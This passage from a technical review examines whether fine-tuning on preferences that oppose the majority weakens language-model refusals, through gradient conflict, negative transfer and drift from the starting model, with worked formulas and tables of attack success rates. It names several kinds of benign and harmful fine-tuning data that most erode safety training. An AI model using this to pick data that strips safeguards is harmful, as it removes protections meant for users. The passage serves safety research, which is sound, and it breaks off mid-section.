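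$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{pref}}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{pref}}$$

To a first-order approximation, a negative dot product between the preference and safety gradients means that a step of preference training raises the safety loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation to work out how safety training affects a model's other abilities. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (the same direction).

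Take a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero, and these losses:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \tfrac12(a-2)^2 + \tfrac12(b-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{safe}} = \tfrac12(a+1)^2 + \tfrac12(b-1)^2$$

Raising $b$ lowers both losses, while raising $a$ lowers the preference loss but raises the safety loss. The gradients are $g_{\text{pref}} = (-2,-1)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (1,-1)$, so their dot product is −1 and their cosine is −0.32. A step of size 0.1 moves the model to $(0.2, 0.1)$ and reduces the preference loss from 2.5 to 2.025. The safety loss rises by 0.125, compared with the 0.1 predicted by the formula. The approximation is much better for small steps. With a step of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.01 and the true rise is 0.01025.

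Most fine-tuning uses an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. In the example, it would raise both $a$ and $b$ by 0.1, and the predicted change in safety would be $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. Conflicting gradients therefore don't always produce an update that is predicted to reduce safety.

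### How dissenting labels change the push

Suppose a reward model scores the consensus answer $m$ points above the alternative, and a user picks the consensus answer with probability $p$. The average Bradley-Terry loss on such pairs, and its slope, are

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = \sigma(m) - p$$

Gradient descent changes the margin $m$ in proportion to $p - \sigma(m)$, where $p$ is how often the user actually agrees with the consensus choice and $\sigma(m)$ is the probability the reward model assigns to that choice. The margin stops changing when the two are equal.

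In PersonalLLM, users' agreement with the majority ranges from 0.33 to 0.93. If the starting margin is 2, the model predicts that a user will make the consensus choice 88% of the time, which is close for the user at 0.93 but far too high for the user at 0.33.

DPO, by contrast, starts with a margin of zero. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between $\Delta$ for the consensus answer and $\Delta$ for the alternative, and both are zero before training because the model is identical to its frozen copy. The initial push is therefore proportional to $p - 0.5$.

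| Training | Majority agreement | Starting margin | Initial push | Margin at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.93 | 2 | +0.05 | 2.59 |
| Reward model | 0.33 | 2 | −0.55 | −0.71 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0 | +0.43 | 2.59 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.71 |

The dissenter shifts the reward model's margin much more than the other user does, but produces a smaller average gradient in DPO. This is because a third of the dissenter's labels agree with the majority, and these cancel half of the two-thirds that disagree. If safety loss depended only on the size of the average gradient, distance from consensus would predict more damage to this reward model and less to a model trained with DPO.

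The calculation assumes that all pairs have the same margin and affect the parameters in the same way, and that dissent is spread evenly over them. Real users are unlikely to fit these assumptions. Someone might side with the majority except when an answer is long, and if a model learns this exception, the agreeing and dissenting labels will not cancel out. The weights on individual labels then matter more than the average. With a margin of 2, a dissenting label has a weight of 0.88 in the reward model's gradient and an agreeing label has a weight of 0.12. The gradient formula in *InfoPO* (2025) implies that every label in DPO starts with a weight of 0.5.

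In experiments that pooled mixed preferences, the majority's labels outweighed the minority's, as expected. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO training of two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, raised the margins on pairs labelled with the majority's preference, while the margins on minority pairs, already negative, fell further.

### Why opposing the majority need not weaken refusals

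So far the derivation concerns only the user's taste. To connect it to safety, write $\nabla_\theta m$ for the direction in the parameters that widens the consensus margin fastest. The chain rule gives $g_{\text{pref}} = (\sigma(m) - p)\,\nabla_\theta m$, and substituting this into the first-order formula gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \eta\,\big(p - \sigma(m)\big)\,k, \qquad k = g_{\text{safe}} \cdot \nabla_\theta m$$

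The number $k$ measures how fast the safety loss rises as the consensus margin widens. With $k = -1$ and a step of 0.1, the reward-model dissenter raises the safety loss by 0.055 and the user at 0.93 lowers it by 0.005. With $k = +1$ the signs reverse, so the dissenter makes the model safer. With $k = 0$ neither user has a first-order effect on the safety loss.

Fine-tuning a model on tastes that oppose the majority's harms safety only if taste and safety share parameters and strengthening the majority's taste also strengthens safety. For example, most people may like a careful tone, and the model may use some of the same parameters to sound careful and to refuse. Fine-tuning on the preferences of a user who dislikes caution would then weaken refusals. But if most people like eager, detailed answers, fine-tuning on the preferences of a user who likes short ones might strengthen refusals.

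In DPO, two users with opposite labels have exactly opposite gradients on the first step, so if one user's labels raise the safety loss to first order, the other's must lower it. When both users' models become less safe, at least one of the declines in safety must have another explanation.

Some evidence suggests that preferences and safety share parts of a model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both. The neurons most active for each objective overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random within the same layers. They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from the single-objective models into a model trained on both. On safety tasks, copying from the helpful model tended to have the opposite effect to copying from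 the harmless model. On helpfulness tasks, there was almost no consistent pattern.

Switching off the neurons linked to helpfulness in the helpful reward models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5. Fine-tuning on the preferences of a user who dislikes the helpful answers most people prefer could therefore plausibly improve safety. But helpfulness and harmlessness labels often concern the same decision, whether to answer a risky request, and preferences about length or tone might have far less to do with refusals.

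Still, training examples on unrelated subjects can have related gradients. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied models that became harmful on other subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. The gradients of the insecure examples aligned with those of the unrelated harmful answers. This alignment separated insecure examples from matched secure ones with an AUC of up to 0.865, meaning that a random insecure example would score higher than a random secure one up to 86.5% of the time. The gradients for a taste could be similarly related to those for refusals, but someone would have to measure this.

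### Harmful data produces measurable conflict

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of a user's training data and the gradient of a safety objective. They varied the proportion of harmful questions with harmful answers in the user's data.

| Share of harmful data | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 88.9° |
| 25% | −0.05 | 92.9° |
| 50% | −0.09 | 95.2° |
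| 75% | −0.13 | 97.5° |
| 100% | −0.16 | 99.2° |

The steady fall is good evidence that harmful data creates gradient conflict, as one would expect, because harmful answers and refusals are competing responses to similar requests. Yi and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that removes the conflicting part of each update. They don't report the spread of the cosines, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be less certain than the overall trend.

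*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi et al., 2025) reports a similar trend in a Llama-3-8B model that had no prior safety training and was trained on user data and safety data together. The average cosine fell from 0.110 with no harmful data to 0.039 when half the user data was harmful. It never became negative, perhaps because a model without safety training can learn to follow instructions from both datasets.

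Even the all-harmful dataset in the *SafeGrad* table gives an update nearly perpendicular to the safety gradient, with a cosine of −0.16. For gradients of equal length, a small step therefore raises the safety loss 16% as fast as training directly against safety would, though many such steps can add up. But the measured conflict doesn't track the damage closely when few of the examples are harmful. In the default setup of Yi and colleagues, a model gave unsafe answers to 35% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on data with 5% harmful examples. Interpolating between the first two rows of the table puts the cosine for such data close to zero.

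### Benign data remains unexplained

With no harmful data, the cosine was 0.02, so the first-order formula predicts a slight improvement in safety. But benign fine-tuning can greatly weaken refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that training all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%.

These two results don't strictly contradict each other. Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters frozen. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also tested LoRA and found an attack success rate of only 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples, although it reached 44.8% with 5,000. The benign data in the *SafeGrad* experiment may therefore have done little damage to safety, leaving little for the cosine to explain. A proper test would measure the cosine and the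 loss of safety in the same training run.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closer to such a test by choosing benign examples according to their gradients. The table shows attack success for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Two of the versions had received extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000, and neither gave any unsafe answers on this test before this fine-tuning.

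| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of six comparisons, by up to 29 points, but safety still collapsed. The researchers conclude that conflict affects the severity of the damage but isn't necessary for it. That seems broadly right, though the first ranking is a weak test. It orders examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful data, and an example can differ from harmful data without agreeing with safety data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that examples at the bottom of such a ranking could also break safety. Comparing each example with safe data as well as harmful data made the ranking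 much better at finding the dangerous ones. On the Dolly instruction dataset, attack success after fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples rose from 4.9% to 53.3%.

The size of the gradient matters as well as its direction. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of 3,000 benign Dolly examples. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, to 12.7% with random examples and to 5.8% with examples whose gradients were near the median. Many of the large gradients came from tasks where the target answer was very short but the model would normally have answered at length.

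Dissent might also cause damage by producing larger updates. A reward model that already favours the consensus gives much more weight to dissenting labels, so a dissenter's data could move the model further even if their taste is unrelated to safety. Gradients that start out orthogonal to safety may not stay that way, because *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that curvature can later bend training towards safety-sensitive directions.

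### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements on preference data. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, and compared the two objectives' gradients during the second stage. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

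| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on first objective, before and after second stage | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | −0.004 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | −0.007 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | −0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | +0.028 |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | Honest | 85.1% → 87.8% | +0.004 |
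| UltraFeedback | Honest | Following instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | −0.001 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose | Coherent | 86.1% → 80.1% | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent | Verbose | 66.0% → 57.0% | −0.002 |

The gradient cosines don't predict the losses. Helpfulness accuracy fell by about 10 points in the one run with a clearly positive cosine, although that run's average margin rose. In HH-RLHF, later harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the helpfulness margin, although the cosine was only −0.007. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause. They call the evidence suggestive because they took only five to eight readings per run and looked only at LoRA parameters.

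Their first-stage results bear more directly on the sign of $k$. Training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1% on HH-RLHF but raised it to 73.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Since the effect of training on helpfulness can change direction between datasets, we shouldn't assume that agreeing with a majority about style is good for safety.

Other methods also give mixed results. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) found moderate positive cosines between the total weight changes from training on each objective. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) compared the directions associated with each value inside attention heads, the components that pass information between words. In four models, harmlessness and helpfulness were about 64° to 72° apart, while harmlessness and honesty were close to 90° apart. Neither result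 shows opposition, but total weight changes and internal directions can differ from the gradients at any one training step.

Sun and colleagues found that safety training with DPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. When they removed the part of each safety update that lay along the gradient for truthfulness examples, accuracy was 3.2%. Removing the part along the gradient for helpfulness examples left it at only 1.9%. This intervention is better evidence that gradient interference caused a loss than cosine similarity alone, though the scores are very low and MMLU hardly changed. It also tested whether safety training damages knowledge, not whether preferences damage safety.

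### Interpreting cosines near zero

Unrelated gradients have a negative dot product about half the time by chance. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) illustrates this with a model that both interprets and generates images. Across 200 batches of preference data, the cosine between the gradients for the two tasks averaged −0.0001 and was negative in 47.5% of batches. Counting negative cosines can therefore make conflict look common where there is none. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflict between user and safety gradients in a large fraction of training steps, but this means little without a comparison to the rate expected by chance. Ham and colleagues report conflict in 35% to 46% of gradients, which is less often than unrelated gradients would conflict.

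A cosine over the whole model can also hide conflict in a small part of it. Bach and colleagues note that cosines over billions of parameters tend towards zero. They compared training gradients with the direction back to the model's state before safety training, using only the 1,000 parameters in each group that safety training had changed most. For large-gradient examples, the cosine was −0.004 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B but 0.276 in one part of the last layer. In that same part, the cosine for medium-gradient examples was 0.244, so direction explains little of why the large-gradient examples did more damage.

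Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, scored each attention head by how much its safety and general-ability gradients conflicted and how much each ability depended on it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B safety training that updated only a quarter of its heads. Updating the highest-scoring quarter lowered the model's average on four knowledge and reasoning tests from 76.9% to 54.8%. Updating the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it only to 73.3%, and the model became slightly safer. Which heads are updated evidently matters a great deal, but the score combines conflict with dependence, and Cai and colleagues say that conflict alone is not enough to cause harm.

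Conflict between the preference and safety gradients in some attention heads doesn't by itself imply that fine-tuning will increase the safety loss. To first order, the change in that loss depends on the dot product of the two gradients over all the parameters, so agreement in other heads can cancel the conflict. Conflict in some heads could still matter if the optimizer takes larger steps in those heads, or if the safety loss is a poor guide to whether the model refuses.

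No one appears to have published such cosines for users who dissent from a majority. Dong and colleagues report agreement scores and safety losses but no gradients, and Bhandari and colleagues compared objectives rather than different people's preferences. The measurement would be fairly simple, because PersonalLLM already has eight users' labels on the same answers. A researcher could compute each user's gradient in a safe model and compare it with the gradient for refusals. Repeating this with each user's labels shuffled would show how large a cosine to expect from the answers alone.

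## Negative transfer and the similarity of training data

Gradients describe single training steps, but researchers who study multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks, compare finished models. They use the term negative transfer when a model does worse on one task because it also learned another. If unusual preferences damage safety, the evidence gives little support to the idea that they do so because they are far from the model's safety training data. Data that resemble the safety examples can do more damage than distant data, especially if they teach the opposite response.

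### When one task harms another

Early work attributed negative transfer to the distance between datasets. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) formally defined the term, linked the harm to less related data, and proposed a method for filtering such data out. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about fifty remedies in four categories, one of which consisted of ways to estimate how similar two datasets are.

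Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) found no such simple rule in computer vision. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, they trained a network on every combination of five tasks, using images of buildings, and compared each two-task network with a pair of half-size networks that learned one task each. In a small network, learning to label objects made edge detection 35% worse, while learning edge detection made object labelling 3% better. In a network about four times as large, learning to label objects made edge detection 28% better. Across all pairs of tasks, the effects in the small network were almost uncorrelated with those in the large one (correlation 0.08). Relatedness was also a poor guide to which tasks helped each other. Estimating depth and estimating the angle of surfaces both concern three-dimensional shape, yet in the small network they did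 slightly worse together than apart. With only 5% of the training data, most tasks did worse when they shared a network.

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, explained part of this with a simple model in which all tasks share one module and each has its own output. If the solution to one task is the direction $(1,0)$ and the solution to another is $(0,1)$, a shared module of width two can store both, so the tasks need not interact. A module of width one can store only one direction. If it stores $(1,0)$, it solves the first task but is useless for the second. Unrelated tasks may therefore barely affect each other in a large model but compete in a small one.

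The same theory distinguishes similar data from similar solutions. Wu, Zhang and Ré created two tasks with nearly identical solutions but inputs that varied in different directions. Adding a little data from one task hurt performance on the other, but adding a lot improved it.

Extra capacity doesn't always remove the harm. In *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023), a harmful pair of tasks stayed harmful at every network width the researchers tried. A chatbot also lacks the separate outputs that Wu, Zhang and Ré assumed. If safety training teaches it to refuse a prompt and a user's data teach it to comply with the same prompt, no amount of capacity will let it do both.

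### What language models changed

Later experiments on language models made similarity of subject look even less useful as a predictor. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets and tested each copy on the other tasks. The original model judged the sentiment of reviews from the online shop Flipkart correctly 64% of the time. Training on Amazon reviews lowered this to 40%, while training on toxicity labels raised it to 84%. Training on code helped more on school maths problems than training on arithmetic did.

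Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to properties such as the length of the answers and the balance of the labels. When they raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data from about 20% to 50%, the model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77% to 58%. Data from a user with unusual preferences might do damage in the same way, for instance because the preferred answers are very short. In that case, the user's disagreement with the majority would not be the cause.

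In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) kept the subject almost constant by generating eight types of exercise from one collection of neuroscience papers. They trained models on different mixtures of these exercises, always with 6,000 examples in total. For Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type of exercise with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions by 5.3 points. Replacing it with critiques of research methods lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. The effects were also asymmetric, since adding multi-step questions made the model worse at definitions. Choosing training exercises by their similarity to the target worked badly because helpful and harmful sources get the same similarity score.

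This pattern was fairly stable across model sizes, unlike the vision results. The effects at four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 with those at 32 billion. The effects changed much more when Siboni and Rostami switched to a collection of medical abstracts, though that collection was also smaller. If the same holds for safety, the content of a user's data should matter more than the size of the model. But these scores came from an automatic comparison with machine-written reference answers, and none of the exercises involved refusals.

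Some combinations of tasks cause little negative transfer. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths alone with one trained on several domains. On 30 competition problems, the broader model did better on 16 and worse on 11. Its average improved, but that average hides the losses on the 11 problems, and a safety average can hide losses in the same way.

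Similarity predicts the loss of knowledge even less well. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the small model OLMo-1B on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured which of its earlier training documents it then predicted less well. This forgetting had a correlation of at most 0.1 with similarity in wording, internal representations or gradients. A much simpler statistical model, which gives each document a fixed tendency to be forgotten and each task a fixed tendency to cause forgetting, explained over half the variation. On this evidence, a user's distance from the original training data would be a poor predictor of which facts a model loses.

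### Safety data that resemble the later task

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, directly tested how the similarity between safety data and later fine-tuning data affects refusals. They varied the safety data and kept the later fine-tuning data fixed. They started with a Llama-2-7B model that had no safety training and a set of 7,774 harmful prompts paired with safe responses. For each later task, they ranked these safety examples by how closely a model's internal representations of them matched its representations of the task's examples.

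They then trained separate models on ordinary conversations mixed with the most similar safety examples, the least similar ones or a random selection. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on one of two harmless datasets, Alpaca (general instructions with answers) or SAMSum (chat conversations with summaries). Before this last step, models trained with the same number of safety examples were about equally safe. They gave harmful answers to roughly 7% of harmful requests if they had seen 5,000 safety examples and 21% to 22% if they had seen 1,000. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning.

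| Later fine-tuning | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| Alpaca with added safety examples | 5,000 | 27.7% | 23.0% | 17.3% |

The paper's headline difference of up to 10.33 percentage points matches the last row, where the researchers also mixed a small number of safety examples into the Alpaca data as a defence. Without a defence, the gap between the most and least similar safety data was 3 to 7 points. The published percentages fit a test of 300 requests, and at that size chance could easily produce a gap of 4 points between two equally safe models. The result is more convincing because the similar safety data did worse in all twelve comparisons that Hsiung and colleagues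 ran on Alpaca and SAMSum with this model, including those with defences.

The full ordering is less reliable. With 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, the random selection did worst by a wide margin. With 5,000 safety examples, the order of the two extremes reversed when the later data was 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, at 67.0% for the most similar and 69.7% for the least. Some gaps on other models were larger, such as 20 points for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum, but several of those models were not equally safe to begin with.

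The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Models trained on all 7,774 examples gave harmful answers 32.3% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, lower than with any of the smaller selections. Similar safety examples are therefore still worth having, though they seem to protect a model less well than the same number of dissimilar ones. The effect of similarity might also be larger than it appears in the 5,000-example rows, because two selections of 5,000 from a pool of 7,774 must share at least 2,226 examples.

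Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of examples similar to the later task leaves a model prone to overfitting. Safety may also erode because the safety examples teach the model to refuse requests, while Alpaca teaches it to do what the user asks. If the model represents the two sets of examples similarly, training on Alpaca could overwrite what it learned about refusing. The results are consistent with both explanations. The similarity measure may also reflect the format or length of an answer as much as its subject.

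### Similar subject, opposed judgement

A mathematical model by Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, shows why similar inputs can be dangerous. A linear network learns one task and then another. Let $\rho_a$ be the correlation between the two tasks' input features, and $\rho_b$ the correlation between the answers they require. Hiratani derives how much learning the first task helps with the second (transfer) and how much of the first survives afterwards (retention):

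$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a), \qquad \text{retention} = 1 - \rho_a^2\,(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

A retention of 1 means that the network has lost nothing, and 0 means that it is no better at the first task than before it learned anything. Here are some values from the formulas:

| Input similarity | Answer similarity | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
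| 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The network forgets almost nothing when the two tasks' inputs have little in common, whatever answers the new task requires. If the inputs are the same, how much it forgets depends entirely on those answers. The formulas cover only correlations of zero or more, but the case of fully reversed answers is easy to work out. The network then gives the negative of each right answer on the first task, so its squared error there is four times that of a network that always outputs zero.

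Distance alone can't predict forgetting, even when the answers agree. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) found that forgetting can peak at an intermediate level of input similarity. This effect is small in Hiratani's formula, where retention falls only to 0.94. Real fine-tuning usually stops long before a model has fully learned the new data, so the formulas are a guide to the direction of the effects but not their size.

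Language models show a similar pattern. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives an approximate formula for how training on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the probabilities of answers to another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

The term $K$ measures how strongly the model's parameters connect the two prompts, $G$ depends on the answer being taught, and $A$ adjusts for the model's current probabilities at $x'$. Roughly, the similarity between the prompts determines how much training on one changes the model's output on the other, and the answer being taught determines the direction of that change.

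The researchers found that toxic prompts were strongly connected to harmless prompts that merely sound toxic, such as "How to kill a python process". When they taught three models to refuse toxic prompts, two refused over 90% of them, but the models also refused more than 20% of the harmless ones. The connection should also work in reverse, so teaching a model to comply with alarming but harmless requests could make it comply with some dangerous ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

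Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, reach a related result for models that train on safety data and task data together. They prove that the extra loss on the new task is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the safety data, $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in them, and the KL divergence compares the answers that the safety data and the task data give to it. The sum is zero if the datasets share no prompts, and also if they share prompts but agree on the answers. The theorem limits the damage to the new task, though, and not the damage to safety. It also assumes a model flexible enough to learn both sets of answers. In the experiments, a general instruction dataset stood in for the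 safety data, so they say little about refusals.

The clearest example from preference data comes from an older paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes reward models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, each containing 42,000 comparisons. A model trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. Each model had evidently learned something relevant to the other kind of label but applied it in the wrong direction.

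These results explain how similarity can predict damage in one experiment but barely predict it in another. Training on inputs similar to earlier ones can change what the model already learned, but whether the change helps or harms depends on the answers in the new data. This explanation is incomplete, since Jin and Ren found that even gradient products, which take the answers into account, barely predicted forgetting. Still, negative transfer is most plausible when the new data are close to safety training in subject but opposed to it in judgement.

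### Two kinds of dissenter

Labels that favour helping with dangerous requests cover similar subjects to the safety training but make the opposite judgement. Training on the labels of a dissenter who makes such choices should therefore weaken refusals, and more such pairs should weaken them further. A person who finds the majority too permissive might agree with the majority exactly as often, but training on that person's labels should make the model refuse more, including some harmless requests. The erosion of refusals therefore depends on whether the labels oppose the safety training, and labels can oppose the majority without doing so.

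Someone who disagrees with the majority only about prose style might prefer terse answers to questions about cooking or history. These prompts are very different from the safety data, and choosing between a short and a long answer involves no judgement about harmful requests. A model trained on this person's preferences should therefore lose about as much safety as one trained on the majority's style labels for the same pairs. That loss could still be substantial, since refusals fell sharply in *When Safety Routing Breaks* after training on harmless examples. Knowledge declined less in that study, with accuracy on science questions falling by only about 10%. *Follow the Gradient* also notes that some harmless-looking examples weaken refusals much more than others. But these risks come from the prompts and answers, so they should apply to conformists and dissenters alike.

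Some preferences fall between the two cases. A dislike of cautious wording is about style, but it could carry over to refusals. A preference for agreeable answers is harmless in small talk but harmful when the user is wrong about a fact.

A single agreement score doesn't show whether a user departs from the majority on safety or on style. Imagine 1,000 preference pairs, of which 50 concern dangerous requests. One user agrees with the majority on everything except those 50 and scores 0.95. Another agrees on all 50 but disagrees on 633 questions of style and scores 0.37. If subject and judgement matter in the way described here, the first user's data should weaken refusals more, although the second user is much further from the consensus. Researchers could test this by calculating agreement separately for safety pairs and style pairs, fine-tuning a copy of the same model on each user's labels,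 and checking which of the two scores predicts how much refusals weaken.

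## Drift from the starting model and the loss of earlier abilities

A rival explanation for safety loss is that a model loses more of its earlier abilities the further fine-tuning moves its outputs from those of the starting model. Unusual preferences would then do extra damage only if they required extra movement. There is fairly good evidence of this for knowledge and general skills, but much less for refusals.

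### Measuring movement

The KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, a detailed one with probability 0.9 and a terse one with probability 0.1. If training makes them equally likely, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37$. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.51, so the divergence depends on their order. The table shows how far a model has to diverge from the starting model before it gives the preferred answer 90% of the time.

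| Starting probability of the preferred answer | KL from starting to fine-tuned model | KL from fine-tuned to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 2.22 | 3.82 |

A proof in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) implies a more general version. If $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that are acceptable, fine-tuning it to give only acceptable answers must move it by at least $-\log p$, measured in the second direction. This minimum is 0.69 if half the starting model's answers were acceptable and 4.6 if one in a hundred was. Training on a popular preference that the model rarely satisfies should therefore do more damage than training on an unpopular one that it often satisfies.

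### Forgetting in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They gave the fine-tuned language models six existing tests, covering common sense, academic knowledge, coding, following instructions and resistance to common falsehoods. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning that reached similar accuracy on the new task lowered them.

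To find out why, the researchers built a toy version that they could train hundreds of times. They trained a small network to sort images of digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of outputs could be perfectly accurate. A quadratic function of the KL divergence on the digit images explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in its internal activity explained 52% to 55%.

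Two supervised runs with different arbitrary labels fell on the same curve. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they deliberately reduced how far the network moved from its starting point and forgetting fell as well.

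In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates, which is plausible but untested. The six tests mostly measured knowledge and skills. Only TruthfulQA related to honesty, and none measured refusals.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated, whereas off-policy training uses answers from elsewhere, such as a fixed dataset. On the chemistry questions, a version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers caused about as little forgetting as the full version. SimPO, a relative of DPO trained on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Learning from comparisons therefore did not by itself reduce forgetting, which matters for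 personalization because DPO usually learns from fixed pairs too.

Movement and gradient conflict may also be related. In the toy network, the training steps that changed the outputs most tended to point more in the direction that causes forgetting. A large KL divergence could partly reflect many conflicting steps adding up.

### When more movement does less damage

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer academic questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. The correlation between this drop and KL divergence was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. The table gives the drop in percentage points for their two smallest models, with the KL divergence in brackets.

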